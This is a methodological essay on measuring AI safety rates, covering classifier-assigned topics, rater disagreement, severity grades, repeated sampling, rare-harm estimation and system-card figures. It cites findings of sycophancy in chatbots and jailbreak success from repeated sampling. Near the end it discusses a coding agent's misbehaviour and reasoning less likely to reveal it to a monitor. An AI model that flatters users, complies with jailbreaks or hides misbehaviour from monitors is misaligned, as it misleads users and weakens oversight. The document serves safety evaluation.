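In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts on two topics, A and B, 40 are clearly about A, and 10% of the responses to them are harmful. Another 40 are clearly about B, and 30% of the responses to them are harmful. The remaining 20 are ambiguous, each with a 0.6 probability of being about A, so 12 of them belong to A and 8 to B.

First suppose that harm depends on the true topic even among the ambiguous prompts. The true rates are 10% for A and 30% for B, and the ambiguous prompts produce 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 harmful responses on average, or 18%. Thresholding puts all 20 in A and gives it a rate of (4 + 3.6)/60, or 12.7%. Weighting gives A 60% of the ambiguous prompts and 60% of their harmful responses, for a rate of (4 + 2.16)/52, or 11.8%. It gives B the rest, which lowers B's rate to 28%.

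Suppose instead that every ambiguous prompt has a 20% chance of a harmful response, whatever its true topic. The table shows both cases and a third method, which leaves out the ambiguous prompts.

| | A, harm follows true topic | B | Gap | A, all ambiguous prompts at 20% | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 | 12.3% | 28.3% | 16.0 |
| Thresholding | 12.7% | 30.0% | 17.3 | 13.3% | 30.0% | 16.7 |
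| Weighting | 11.8% | 28.0% | 16.2 | 12.3% | 28.3% | 16.0 |
| Clear prompts only | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 |

Weighting gives the exact gap in the second case, where harm depends only on what the classifier sees. In the first case, weighting narrows the gap more than thresholding does. Leaving out the ambiguous prompts gives the exact gap in the first case but exaggerates it in the second.

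The evaluator can't tell from the harm labels and the membership probabilities which case applies. An 18% rate among the ambiguous prompts could mean that harm depends on the true topic, or that each prompt has an 18% chance of a harmful response. The true rates would be 10% and 30% under the first explanation, and 11.8% and 28% under the second.

Thresholding also gets the category sizes wrong, putting 60 prompts in A when only 52 belong there. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves that choosing the most likely class can inflate that class's size even when the probabilities are calibrated. A more accurate classifier reduces this bias, but only a perfect one is guaranteed to remove it. The paper also gives a way to assign single labels that can eliminate the bias using only the predicted probabilities. Correct sizes don't guarantee correct rates.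 If an evaluator randomly assigned 12 of the ambiguous prompts to A and 8 to B, the sizes would be correct, but the expected rates would be the same as with weighting.

### Where the errors come from

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) derives the bias of both estimators for a problem in lending. US credit card and car loan companies must show they don't discriminate by race, but the law doesn't let them ask applicants' race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. One such analysis supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics said the method overstated racial gaps.

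The bias of a thresholded rate comes from two groups: outsiders, whom the classifier wrongly puts in the category, and missing members, whom it wrongly leaves out. Let $f$ be the share of the assigned cases that are outsiders, and $m$ the share of true members that are missing. The formula in *Fairness Under Unawareness* has three products, which simplify to

$$\text{bias} = f\,\Delta_1 - m\,\Delta_2.$$

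Here $\Delta_1$ is the outsiders' rate and $\Delta_2$ is the missing members' rate, each minus the rate of the correctly assigned members. In the first case of the example, 8 of the 60 prompts assigned to A are outsiders, and their harm rate is 20 points higher than that of the other 52, so A's rate is 2.7 points too high. In the second case, B is missing 8 of its 48 members, and their harm rate is 10 points lower than that of the other 40, so B's rate is 1.7 points too high.

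Each category has its own $f$, $m$, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, and the terms can add up or cancel, so thresholding can widen or narrow a gap. The table has an example of each.

The weighted estimator has only one source of bias, which Chen, Kallus and colleagues express as a covariance between membership and outcome among cases that look the same to the classifier. For yes-or-no outcomes it can be written as

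$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)\,d]}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the category's share of all prompts and $d$ is the harm rate of members minus that of non-members with the same $q$. Clear prompts contribute nothing, because $q(1-q)$ is zero when $q$ is 0 or 1. In the first case, the ambiguous prompts are 20% of the total, $q(1-q)$ is 0.24 and $d$ is −20 points for A, so A's rate is 0.2 × 0.24 × 20/0.52, or 1.8 points, too high.

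The sign of $d$ determines whether weighting narrows or widens a gap. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) prove in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that if one of two groups has the higher rate at every combination of features the classifier uses, weighting always understates the gap between them. Weighting can also widen a gap. In one of the invented loan examples in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, group a makes up 70 of 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood and 30 of 100 in a poor one, and group b makes up the rest. The approval rates are as follows.

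| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 70% | 80% |
| Poor neighbourhood | 20% | 30% |

Overall, the bank approves 55% of group a and 45% of group b, a gap of 10 points. Thresholding treats everyone in the rich neighbourhood as group a and everyone in the poor one as group b, which gives a gap of 46 points. Weighting gives a gap of 18 points, which is also too large, because the bank approves a larger share of group b than of group a within each neighbourhood.

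In a simpler version, the bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true gap is then 40 points. Thresholding gives an estimate of 100 points, and weighting gives exactly 40.

### Tests on loans and voters

Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Applicants had reported their race, so the true approval gaps were known. The membership probabilities came from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a neighbourhood-sized area. If a tract was 86% white, every applicant from it got a 0.86 probability of being white. The thresholded estimator assigned a race only when its probability exceeded a cut-off of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, and dropped everyone else. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of dropped applicants from 6.5% to 63%.

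Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the error tended to grow with the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants from tracts where their own group predominated were approved less often than those living elsewhere. A high cut-off kept the applicants from those tracts and dropped many of the others, which exaggerated the gap just as leaving out the ambiguous prompts did in the second case of the example. The cut-off of 0.5 did better only because two opposing errors partly cancelled, and the researchers warn that this may not happen with other data.

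Weighting understated the same gaps. Weighting narrows a gap when white applicants have a higher approval rate than Black or Hispanic applicants in the same tract, and most people lived in tracts where this was true. When the researchers replaced the real decisions with simulated ones that depended only on income, and used income to predict race, weighting measured the gaps exactly.

Weighting can also do worse than thresholding on real data. McCartan and colleagues tested both methods on a sample of one million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered as Democrats. Thresholding gave an estimate of 32.5 points and weighting gave 24.1, even though the likeliest race, predicted from surname and address, was correct for about 80% of voters. This is a severe version of the first case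 in the example, because Black and white voters register differently even when they share a surname and a neighbourhood.

### Which case applies to prompts

Weighting seems at first to suit a chatbot's responses. Chen, Kallus and colleagues point out that it is exact when the outcome is a function's output and the classifier sees all of the function's inputs. A chatbot and a topic classifier can read the same text, so the true topic can affect the response only through words that both have read.

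But the classifier reduces those words to one number, and the chatbot's response may depend on something the classifier missed. Suppose a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and the classifier gives the question a 0.6 probability of being ordinary medical advice and 0.4 of being about self-harm. If the user hinted at despair several messages earlier, the chatbot might use that hint to distinguish the two. Its responses would then differ by true topic among prompts with the same probability, and weighting would be biased. If nothing in the conversation reveals the user's purpose, the chatbot's responses can't depend on it, and weighting works.

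Weighting is therefore most reliable when the classifier interprets conversations about as well as the chatbot does. A small classifier sorting a much stronger model's conversations is more likely to produce the first case.

### Correcting the membership probabilities

One way to remove the bias is to let the membership probability depend on the outcome. In the first case of the example, 1.2 of the 3.6 harmful responses to ambiguous prompts and 10.8 of the 16.4 harmless ones belong to A. The probability that an ambiguous prompt belongs to A is therefore 0.33 if the response is harmful and 0.66 if it is harmless. Weighting with these probabilities instead of 0.6 gives harmful-response rates of exactly 10% for A and 30% for B.

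Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) propose two methods based on this idea in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*. One trains a new model on labelled cases, with the outcome and the old classifier's probability among its inputs. It needs only the old classifier's outputs, so it works with any existing classifier. The researchers report better estimates on home loan and voter data, and show that the estimates are unbiased if the new probabilities meet a condition similar to calibration. For a harm rate, the new probabilities need only be right on average among harmful responses and, separately, among harmless ones.

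This requires people to label topics, but only for the ambiguous prompts. Suppose there were 5,000 prompts in the same proportions as before, with 1,000 ambiguous prompts, 180 of which get a harmful response. People could label all 180 by topic, along with a random 100 of the other 820. With those 280 labels, uncertainty about which topic each prompt belongs to would add only about ±0.3 points to A's rate and ±0.9 to B's.

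McCartan and colleagues avoid labels by making a different assumption, that people of the same race who live in the same place have the same chance of the outcome whatever their surname. With the voter data, this gave estimates of 47.9 and 48.5 points, depending on the model, much closer to the true 54.6 than either standard method's estimate.

The equivalent assumption here is that, among prompts with the same true topic, the harm rate doesn't vary with the classifier's probability. If prompts with a 0.8 probability of A have a harm rate of 14%, and those with a 0.3 probability have a rate of 24%, a straight line through these points gives rates of 10% for A (probability 1) and 30% for B (probability 0). The assumption is risky for safety data because disguising a dangerous request makes it harder to classify and perhaps also harder for the chatbot to refuse. Testing the assumption requires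 true topic labels.

### Rates by topic in studies of chatbot use

Recent studies of real conversations report rates by inferred topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which users asked the chatbot Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic assigned each conversation to one of nine domains, using the most prominent topic if it covered several, so these are thresholded rates. Anthropic notes that its automated graders may miscategorise conversations and that people checked only a small subset of the results.

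The rate for relationships would probably still be high after correcting a fair number of such mistakes. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, which implies a sycophancy rate of about 7% in the other domains combined. If one in ten of the conversations assigned to relationships belonged elsewhere and had that 7% rate, the rate for the correctly assigned ones would be 27%. The misassigned conversations could also have an unusually high rate, for example if Claude's taking sides in a family dispute made a conversation about money look like one about relationships. If half of the misassigned conversations were sycophantic, the rate for the correctly assigned ones would be 22%.

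Rates for small categories are more easily distorted, for the same reason that false alarms distort the rates of rare harms. Suppose 2% of conversations are about some topic, and the classifier finds them all but also includes 1% of the others. About a third of the conversations it assigns to the topic then don't belong there. If the true rate for the topic is 50% and the rate among the wrongly included conversations is 8%, the thresholded rate is 36%.

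*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for this, compared with about 5% each for healthcare and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Language models assigned both the domains and the severity ratings. The severity ratings were within one level of people's ratings more than 95% of the time, but this doesn't measure how often the models put a conversation in the wrong domain.

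Assigning conversations to the wrong domain causes the largest relative errors where the rate is low. If the true rate for software were 0.3%, but 2% of the conversations assigned to it were really about relationships, where the rate is 8%, the measured rate for software would be 0.45%, which is 50% too high. This error would barely affect the comparison with relationships, but it could reverse the order of two technical domains with similar rates.

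Some studies check their labels before using them. For an analysis of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, Anthropic revised its definitions and prompts until Claude and human labellers agreed more than 80% of the time on conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Agreement of 80% can still leave many conversations in a small category that don't belong there, and the resulting bias depends on how their outcomes differ from those of the conversations that do belong. An evaluator can measure that difference by having people check the topics of two random samples from each category, one of conversations with the outcome and one of conversations without it. To find conversations that were wrongly left out of a category, the evaluator must also sample the other categories.

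## Rater disagreement, graded scores and repeated answers

The correction and calibration methods described so far need a true yes or no for each response. Evaluators often get this label by applying a threshold before they calibrate any judge. They may take the majority view of several raters, split a severity scale in two, or give a single verdict for many answers to the same prompt. Better calibration cannot undo these choices, because even a perfect judge would only reproduce the resulting labels.

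### When raters disagree

Suppose many people rate each response in a set, and for every response 40% of them call it harmful. If the evaluator labels each response by majority vote, the harmful-output rate is 0%. If the evaluator averages the ratings instead, the rate is 40%. If 60% of raters called each response harmful, the majority-vote rate would be 100% and the average would be 60%.

The mean rating is the chance that a randomly chosen person would call a randomly chosen response harmful. It suits an evaluator who wants to know how often users see something they themselves find harmful. The majority rate is the share of responses that most people would call harmful, which suits a policy of acting only when most people object.

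A mean of 40% can also arise without disagreement, if all raters judge the same 40% of responses harmful. The majority rate is then also 40%, so publishing both figures lets readers tell the two situations apart.

The majority rate also depends on how many people rate each response. If 40% of the population would object to each response, and the evaluator picks raters at random, one rater per response gives an average majority rate of 40%. Panels of three give 35%, panels of five 32%, panels of eleven 25% and panels of 101 about 2%. The mean rating averages 40% for any panel size.

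A majority is only one possible cut-off. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, label an item positive when the share of raters choosing yes reaches a threshold, and they treat that threshold as a policy decision. They also point out that prediction-powered inference normally takes one person's rating of each item as the truth. If the evaluator picks that person at random, the method estimates the mean rating. If the evaluator calibrates a judge on majority votes from panels of five, the judge estimates the probability that such a panel would say yes. Probabilities calibrated to single ratings can have a different average from those calibrated to panel majorities, even when both are perfectly calibrated.

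### Judges and undecided raters

Raters would still disagree on some items however carefully they read. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) distinguishes ambiguous items, which don't give enough context to infer what the speaker meant, from vague criteria, which use a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Chouldechova and colleagues found both problems in ten published test prompts about political activities. The prompts were supposed to violate a usage policy, but the researchers judged that complying would clearly violate it for one prompt, clearly not violate it for two, and be borderline for seven. Several prompts began with "Can you", which could be taken as a question about the model's abilities.

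If a form asks whether a response is harmful and only offers yes or no, a rater who thinks both answers are reasonable still has to choose one. Suppose 30% of raters are sure the response is harmful, 40% are sure it isn't, and 30% could accept either label. If the undecided raters all choose no, 30% of the ratings are yes and the majority label is no. If they all choose yes, 60% of the ratings are yes and the majority label is yes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that an evaluator can't work out from such forced choices how many raters were undecided, even if nobody makes mistakes. They suggest adding an option such as "maybe", or asking each rater for a "response set" of every label they consider reasonable.

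This matters when choosing a judge, because a language model may resolve undecided cases differently from people. The model can then seem inaccurate even though it agrees with people about what is reasonable, or accurate even though it disagrees.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial models as judges of the toxicity of online comments. They had only forced choices from people, so they had to assume how these related to the response sets people would have given. They varied this assumption with a parameter from 0 to 0.4 and measured how often each judge put a comment on the same side of a 50% threshold as people did. The table compares the judge picked by agreement with majority labels, the judge picked by squared error on response sets, and the best of the five.

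| Parameter | Picked by majority labels | Picked by response sets | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 96% | 100% |

The usual method picked the best judge when the parameter was low and a poor one when it was high. Picking by response sets did the opposite. One judge, Mistral Small, agreed with people on 6% of comments at a parameter of 0 and on all of them at 0.4. That is possible only if nearly every comment crossed the threshold, either in people's ratings or in the judge's. The labels depended heavily on an assumption about undecided raters, which is a good reason to ask raters directly.

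The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges picked with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. That is the largest gap found, so it doesn't show how much worse they typically perform.

In the earlier version's simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change. When the form did not let raters say they were undecided, it took three ratings per item to match one rating on a fully specified form. Raters' careless mistakes had little effect on which judge ranked best, because they affected the comparison with every judge. But they significantly affected the rates estimated from people's ratings, so they matter more to an evaluator who wants a safety rate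 than to one who only wants to rank judges.

### Partial answers and severity scales

The phishing reply in the first section may be harmless even though it isn't a refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing, and that researchers increasingly question this. A safe partial answer counts against the model if the evaluator measures failures to refuse, but in its favour if they measure harmful content.

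Larsen's results show how much the treatment of partial answers can affect a comparison between models. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the time, partly complied 10.9% and fully complied 5.9%. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 90.8%, 3.9% and, by subtraction, 5.3%. If only full compliance counts as a failure, the models are almost level. If partial compliance counts too, Llama's failure rate is 16.9% and Qwen's is 9.2%. Counting each partial answer as half a failure gives about 11% and 7%.

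Refusal rates also depend on where the judge draws the line between grades. Larsen had Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same responses, and it put the two models' refusal rates at 79.3% and 81.3%, which reduced the gap from 7.7 points to 2.0. The two judges agreed on 89% of the labels, but mainly because both labelled most responses as refusals. When Claude labelled a response as partial compliance, the other judge agreed only 47% of the time.

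Other judges use more grades. The judge in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests (Souly et al., 2024), grades each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. These grades describe how harmful a response is, so a 0.5 doesn't mean the response has a 50% chance of being harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) uses this judge and counts any response graded 0.75 or higher as harmful.

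An evaluator could report the mean grade instead. Suppose model A gives the worst possible response 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, while model B gives a response graded 0.5 40% of the time and otherwise refuses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share graded 0.25 or higher | 10% | 40% |
| Share graded 0.5 or higher | 10% | 40% |
| Share graded 0.75 or higher | 10% | 0% |
| Share graded 1 | 10% | 0% |
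| Mean grade | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Model A looks worse with a threshold of 0.75, and model B looks worse on the mean. The two summaries are closely related, because for a grade $g$ on this evenly spaced scale,

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \tfrac14\bigl[P(g\ge 0.25)+P(g\ge 0.5)+P(g\ge 0.75)+P(g=1)\bigr].$$

The mean is therefore the average of the thresholded rates at every level. A single threshold discards all differences between scores on the same side of it, so a reader can't tell from the 0.75 rate alone that model B gives questionable answers 40% of the time. The mean uses every grade, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model produces a few very harmful responses or many mildly harmful ones.

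The mean also depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. If 24% of a third model's responses had the middle grade and the rest were refusals, its mean would be 0.12, slightly worse than model A's. If the middle grade were worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, the mean would be 0.07 and the third model would look safer than A. The share of responses above a threshold grade doesn't change if the grades are renumbered in the same order.

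Apollo Research (2026) evaluates language models as monitors of AI agents. The monitors score every kind of failure on one severity scale from 1 (no issue) to 10, whereas a yes-or-no monitor might detect whether an agent leaked a key or deleted something it shouldn't have. The scores are useful for deciding which actions a person should review first, but their mean would be a poor summary of an agent's safety. If 10 of 1,000 actions score 10 and the rest score 1, the mean is 1.09. The mean is the same if 90 actions score 2 and the rest score 1. Publishing the share of actions at or above each level would show the difference.

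An evaluator can use human grades to correct for the judge's errors in either the mean grade or the share of responses at or above a severity threshold. For the mean, the calibration curve gives the average human grade at each judge grade. For the share, it gives the probability that people would grade a response at or above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and the judge grades a set of responses 0.5. If people grade 20% of them 0.75 or higher, each response counts as 0.2 in the calibrated rate. Applying the threshold directly to the judge's grades would count each one as zero.

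### Single answers, usual answers and any answer

If every prompt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, about 98% of prompts will get at least one in 392 tries, as in the first section. The average rate across all answers is still 1%, and a majority verdict on each prompt's 392 answers gives a rate of 0%.

Write $p$ for a prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer. Averaged over prompts, the single-answer rate is $\mathbb{E}[p]$ and the any-of-$k$ rate is

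$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr].$$

As the number of answers per prompt grows, the majority rate approaches the share of prompts with $p$ above one half. The table shows three models with the same average rate.

| How the risk is spread | Single answer | Majority of 392 | Any of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 1% chance | 1% | 0% | 98% |
| One prompt in 10 has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 0% | 10% |
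| One prompt in 100 always gets a harmful answer, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average risk, the any-of-$k$ rate is highest when every prompt has the same risk, because a prompt counts only once no matter how many of its answers are harmful.

The single-answer rate describes ordinary use, in which each prompt gets one answer. The majority rate describes how the model usually handles a prompt. The any-of-$k$ rate describes what a persistent user could get by asking $k$ times, so it can't be interpreted unless the evaluator states $k$.

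Judge errors also affect the three rates differently. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers at random. The single-answer rate is then 1%, the any-of-49 rate is 39% and the any-of-392 rate is 98%. A false positive rate that is tolerable in an average can therefore account for almost all of the any-of-$k$ rate.

Calibrated probabilities don't fully solve this problem. If each of 49 answers to a prompt has a calibrated probability of 0.01 of being harmful, the average is 1%, but the chance that at least one is harmful depends on how the uncertainties are related. If they are independent, the chance is 39%. If the judge is unsure only whether the request is harmful, either all the answers are harmful or none are, and the chance is 1%. It is simpler to have people read the highest-scoring answers to each prompt, since they need to confirm only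 one harmful answer.

### Experiments with repeated answers

The attack success rate of 0.89 in the first section came from a study that varied the settings controlling how randomly a model chooses its words, and concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues suspected that the any-of-$k$ calculation explained much of the effect. They gave the same 100 prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under the same 49 settings, but collected 49 answers for each combination of prompt and setting, or 240,100 per model. They could then compute both a single-answer rate and an any-of-49 rate for each setting.

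For the 13-billion-parameter model, the single-answer rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer, rose steadily as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of a harmful answer for many prompts but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly higher. The result was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose single-answer rate also rose with temperature.

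Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether repetition alone could explain high published rates. On the 160 unaltered prompts from another study, the smaller model's any-of-50 rate was 0.83 at a temperature of 2. The best of that study's 17 attack methods had a reported rate of 0.88 on the same model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the researchers reasonably conclude that new methods should have to beat repeated sampling of the original prompts.

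In a study of random seeds and temperature, Larsen computed a stability index for each prompt, which is the share of its 20 answers that received the most common label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average index fell from 0.951 at temperature 0 to 0.896 at temperature 1, and the share of prompts whose answers received more than one label rose from 9.5% to 19.6%. Consistency and full compliance were both lowest at temperature 1, where the full compliance rate was 3.0%. Larsen suspects that answers at that temperature were often too incoherent to be useful.

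A single answer's label matched the majority label of all 20 answers for 92.4% of prompts, and the majority label of three answers matched it for 95.0%. Larsen concludes that evaluators should collect at least three answers per prompt. This is good advice for finding out how a model usually treats each prompt, but three answers aren't necessary for estimating the average rate, because the disagreements include the uncommon harmful answers that the average should count. If every prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful answer, a single answer disagrees with the majority for 1% of prompts, which is the true rate of harmful answers.

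Repeated answers are also an inefficient way to make the average more precise. With $N$ answers in total and $k$ per prompt, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{k\,\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N},$$

which is smallest when $k$ is 1. An evaluator who can write more prompts should do that before collecting more answers to the same ones.

A majority verdict can also depend on whether partial answers count as failures. One request for harmful instructions in Larsen's data got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 fully compliant ones. If only full compliance counts as a failure, the single-answer rate is 40% and the majority verdict is "safe". If partial answers count as well, the rate is 85% and the verdict is "unsafe".

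*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses repeated answers to about 90 prompts in 18 categories to estimate the chance that a single answer fails. A shallow test collects three answers per prompt at temperature 0, and a deeper test collects more answers at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Broadwater reports that models with similar scores on the shallow test can have substantially different failure rates on the deeper one.

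The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because at a fixed temperature it doesn't affect the expected rate. If a gap between models appears only in the deeper test, it must come from the higher temperatures or from chance in the smaller sample. Broadwater also counts gibberish and unclassifiable answers as failures, so the resulting rates include more than harmful outputs. The calculations treat answers as independent. Broadwater acknowledges that if they aren't, the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic.

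### Estimating very rare answers

Angell and colleagues gave 313 StrongREJECT prompts to five models and compared one answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 answers generated at temperature 1. The table shows the share of prompts that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | Any of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
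| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen did until each model had answered each prompt about 1,000 times, and to more prompts after that.

With 10,000 answers per prompt, these figures are very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, would mark about 63% of prompts as harmful even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's rate of 17.9% suggests that the judge did better than that on Olmo's answers. If false alarms were equally likely on every prompt, that rate would allow the judge to wrongly flag at most about one harmless answer in 50,000. The judge may make more mistakes on other models' answers.

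The any-of-10,000 rate counts a prompt with one harmful answer the same as a prompt with thousands, so Angell and colleagues also estimate each prompt's probability of a harmful answer. When that probability is low, ordinary sampling requires many answers. If it is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Their solution is importance sampling. They draw $k$ answers from a second model, which resembles the first but gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it:

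$$\hat p = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{second}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is an answer, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge grades it 0.75 or higher and 0 otherwise. Suppose the second model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely to come from the second model as from the original. About 100 of 500 answers from the second model will be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000, for a total of 0.05, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000.

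The estimate is unbiased as long as the second model can produce every answer that the original can. It can still be very noisy if the second model rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer the original would give, because a few answers then have very large weights. The evaluator also needs the probability each model assigns to each answer, which companies often don't provide.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Their reference was 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt, which is a weak check for the rarest harms. If harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the reference sample contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Because $h$ is a thresholded label, the method estimates how often the judge would flag the model's answers, including any the judge flags or misses by mistake.

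Small probabilities matter because so many people use these models. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a million answers a day will include one harmful answer on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. But an estimate for one prompt doesn't reliably predict the risk across a day's requests, because people word their requests differently. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording could change a prompt's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They fitted a statistical model of extreme values to the estimates from many prompts to predict the average and worst-case risk on prompts they hadn't tested.

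## Reporting a safety rate

Developers publish many of their safety rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new AI models. To use such a rate, a reader needs to know what it measures and how much the judge's errors could have changed it.

### Rates in recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has at least five rates for how one model handles dangerous requests about biology.

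| Test | Result for Astra |
|---|---|
| Severe-risk prompts, safe responses | 99.8% |
| Dual-use prompts (with both harmful and legitimate uses), safe responses | 97.0% |
| Severe-risk jailbreaks, refusals | 98.2% |
| High-risk jailbreaks, refusals | 97.3% |
| SecureBio's set of requests that a model should refuse, refusals | 82.9% |

OpenAI ran the first four tests without its production safeguards. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested Astra with safeguards. These should raise the refusal rate, so SecureBio's lower figure must come from different prompts, a different criterion or a different judge. SecureBio counts a response as a refusal if the safeguards block it or if a jury of models labels it as not substantively answering the request. A harmless partial answer could therefore pass OpenAI's test but fail SecureBio's.

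For jailbreaks, OpenAI gives a refusal rate and a 95% interval for each of five categories. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks, with an interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. The rates for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, are all consistent with multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 attacks per category. With 400 attacks, sampling error alone would make the intervals almost exactly as wide as the published ones, so they probably don't account for judge error. If the judge had marked 5% of Astra's genuine refusals as unsafe and made no other mistakes, the true refusal rate would be 96.3%, which is outside the interval.

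The choice of attacks also affects the comparison with older models. OpenAI used attacks that other models had written to beat earlier GPT models, and it expected the earlier models to do badly. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59.0% of the cybersecurity attacks. But a new model with as many weaknesses in different places would also have done better than its predecessor on attacks designed to beat the older model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* repeats the 91.5% and 59% without their intervals. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, but a reader could easily conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol helps with four in ten harmful requests in ordinary use. OpenAI warns in the system card that these results don't represent real traffic.

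Sample sizes matter more for small differences. Astra avoided unnecessary refusals on 97.8% of benign biology prompts, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, although the share of unnecessary refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. The results table doesn't include confidence intervals or the number of prompts. With 1,000 separate prompts for each model, the difference would have a margin of about ±1.1 points, so it could be due to chance.

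OpenAI gives the counts for its simulation of Astra as a coding agent inside the company. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 past tasks, and a monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or above. If the flags are independent, these counts imply a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% for the 53% reduction.

That interval assumes that the monitor catches the same share of both models' misbehaviour. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and in its other tests, Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, and raised no false alarms, the true totals would be about 91 and 85, and most of the improvement would disappear. A comparison therefore needs the monitor's sensitivity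 for each model.

Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports an overall harmless response rate, which is the share of responses to harmful requests that are harmless. The rate is 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, so the measured harmful rates are 1.24% and 2.73%. When harmful rates are this low, a few false alarms make a large difference. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless responses as harmful and caught every harmful one, the true harmful rates would be about 0.24% and 1.75%. Opus 4 would then be about seven times as likely as Opus 4.1 to give a harmful response, instead of about twice as likely.

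Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer "failed and borderline responses" than Opus 4.8 in long conversations about election integrity. A safety rate from this test would depend on whether borderline responses count as failures. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate ones, so a refusal rate on malicious requests alone would have missed the increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

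### Category weights

An overall rate is a weighted average of the category rates:

$$\theta = \sum_g w_g\,\theta_g,$$

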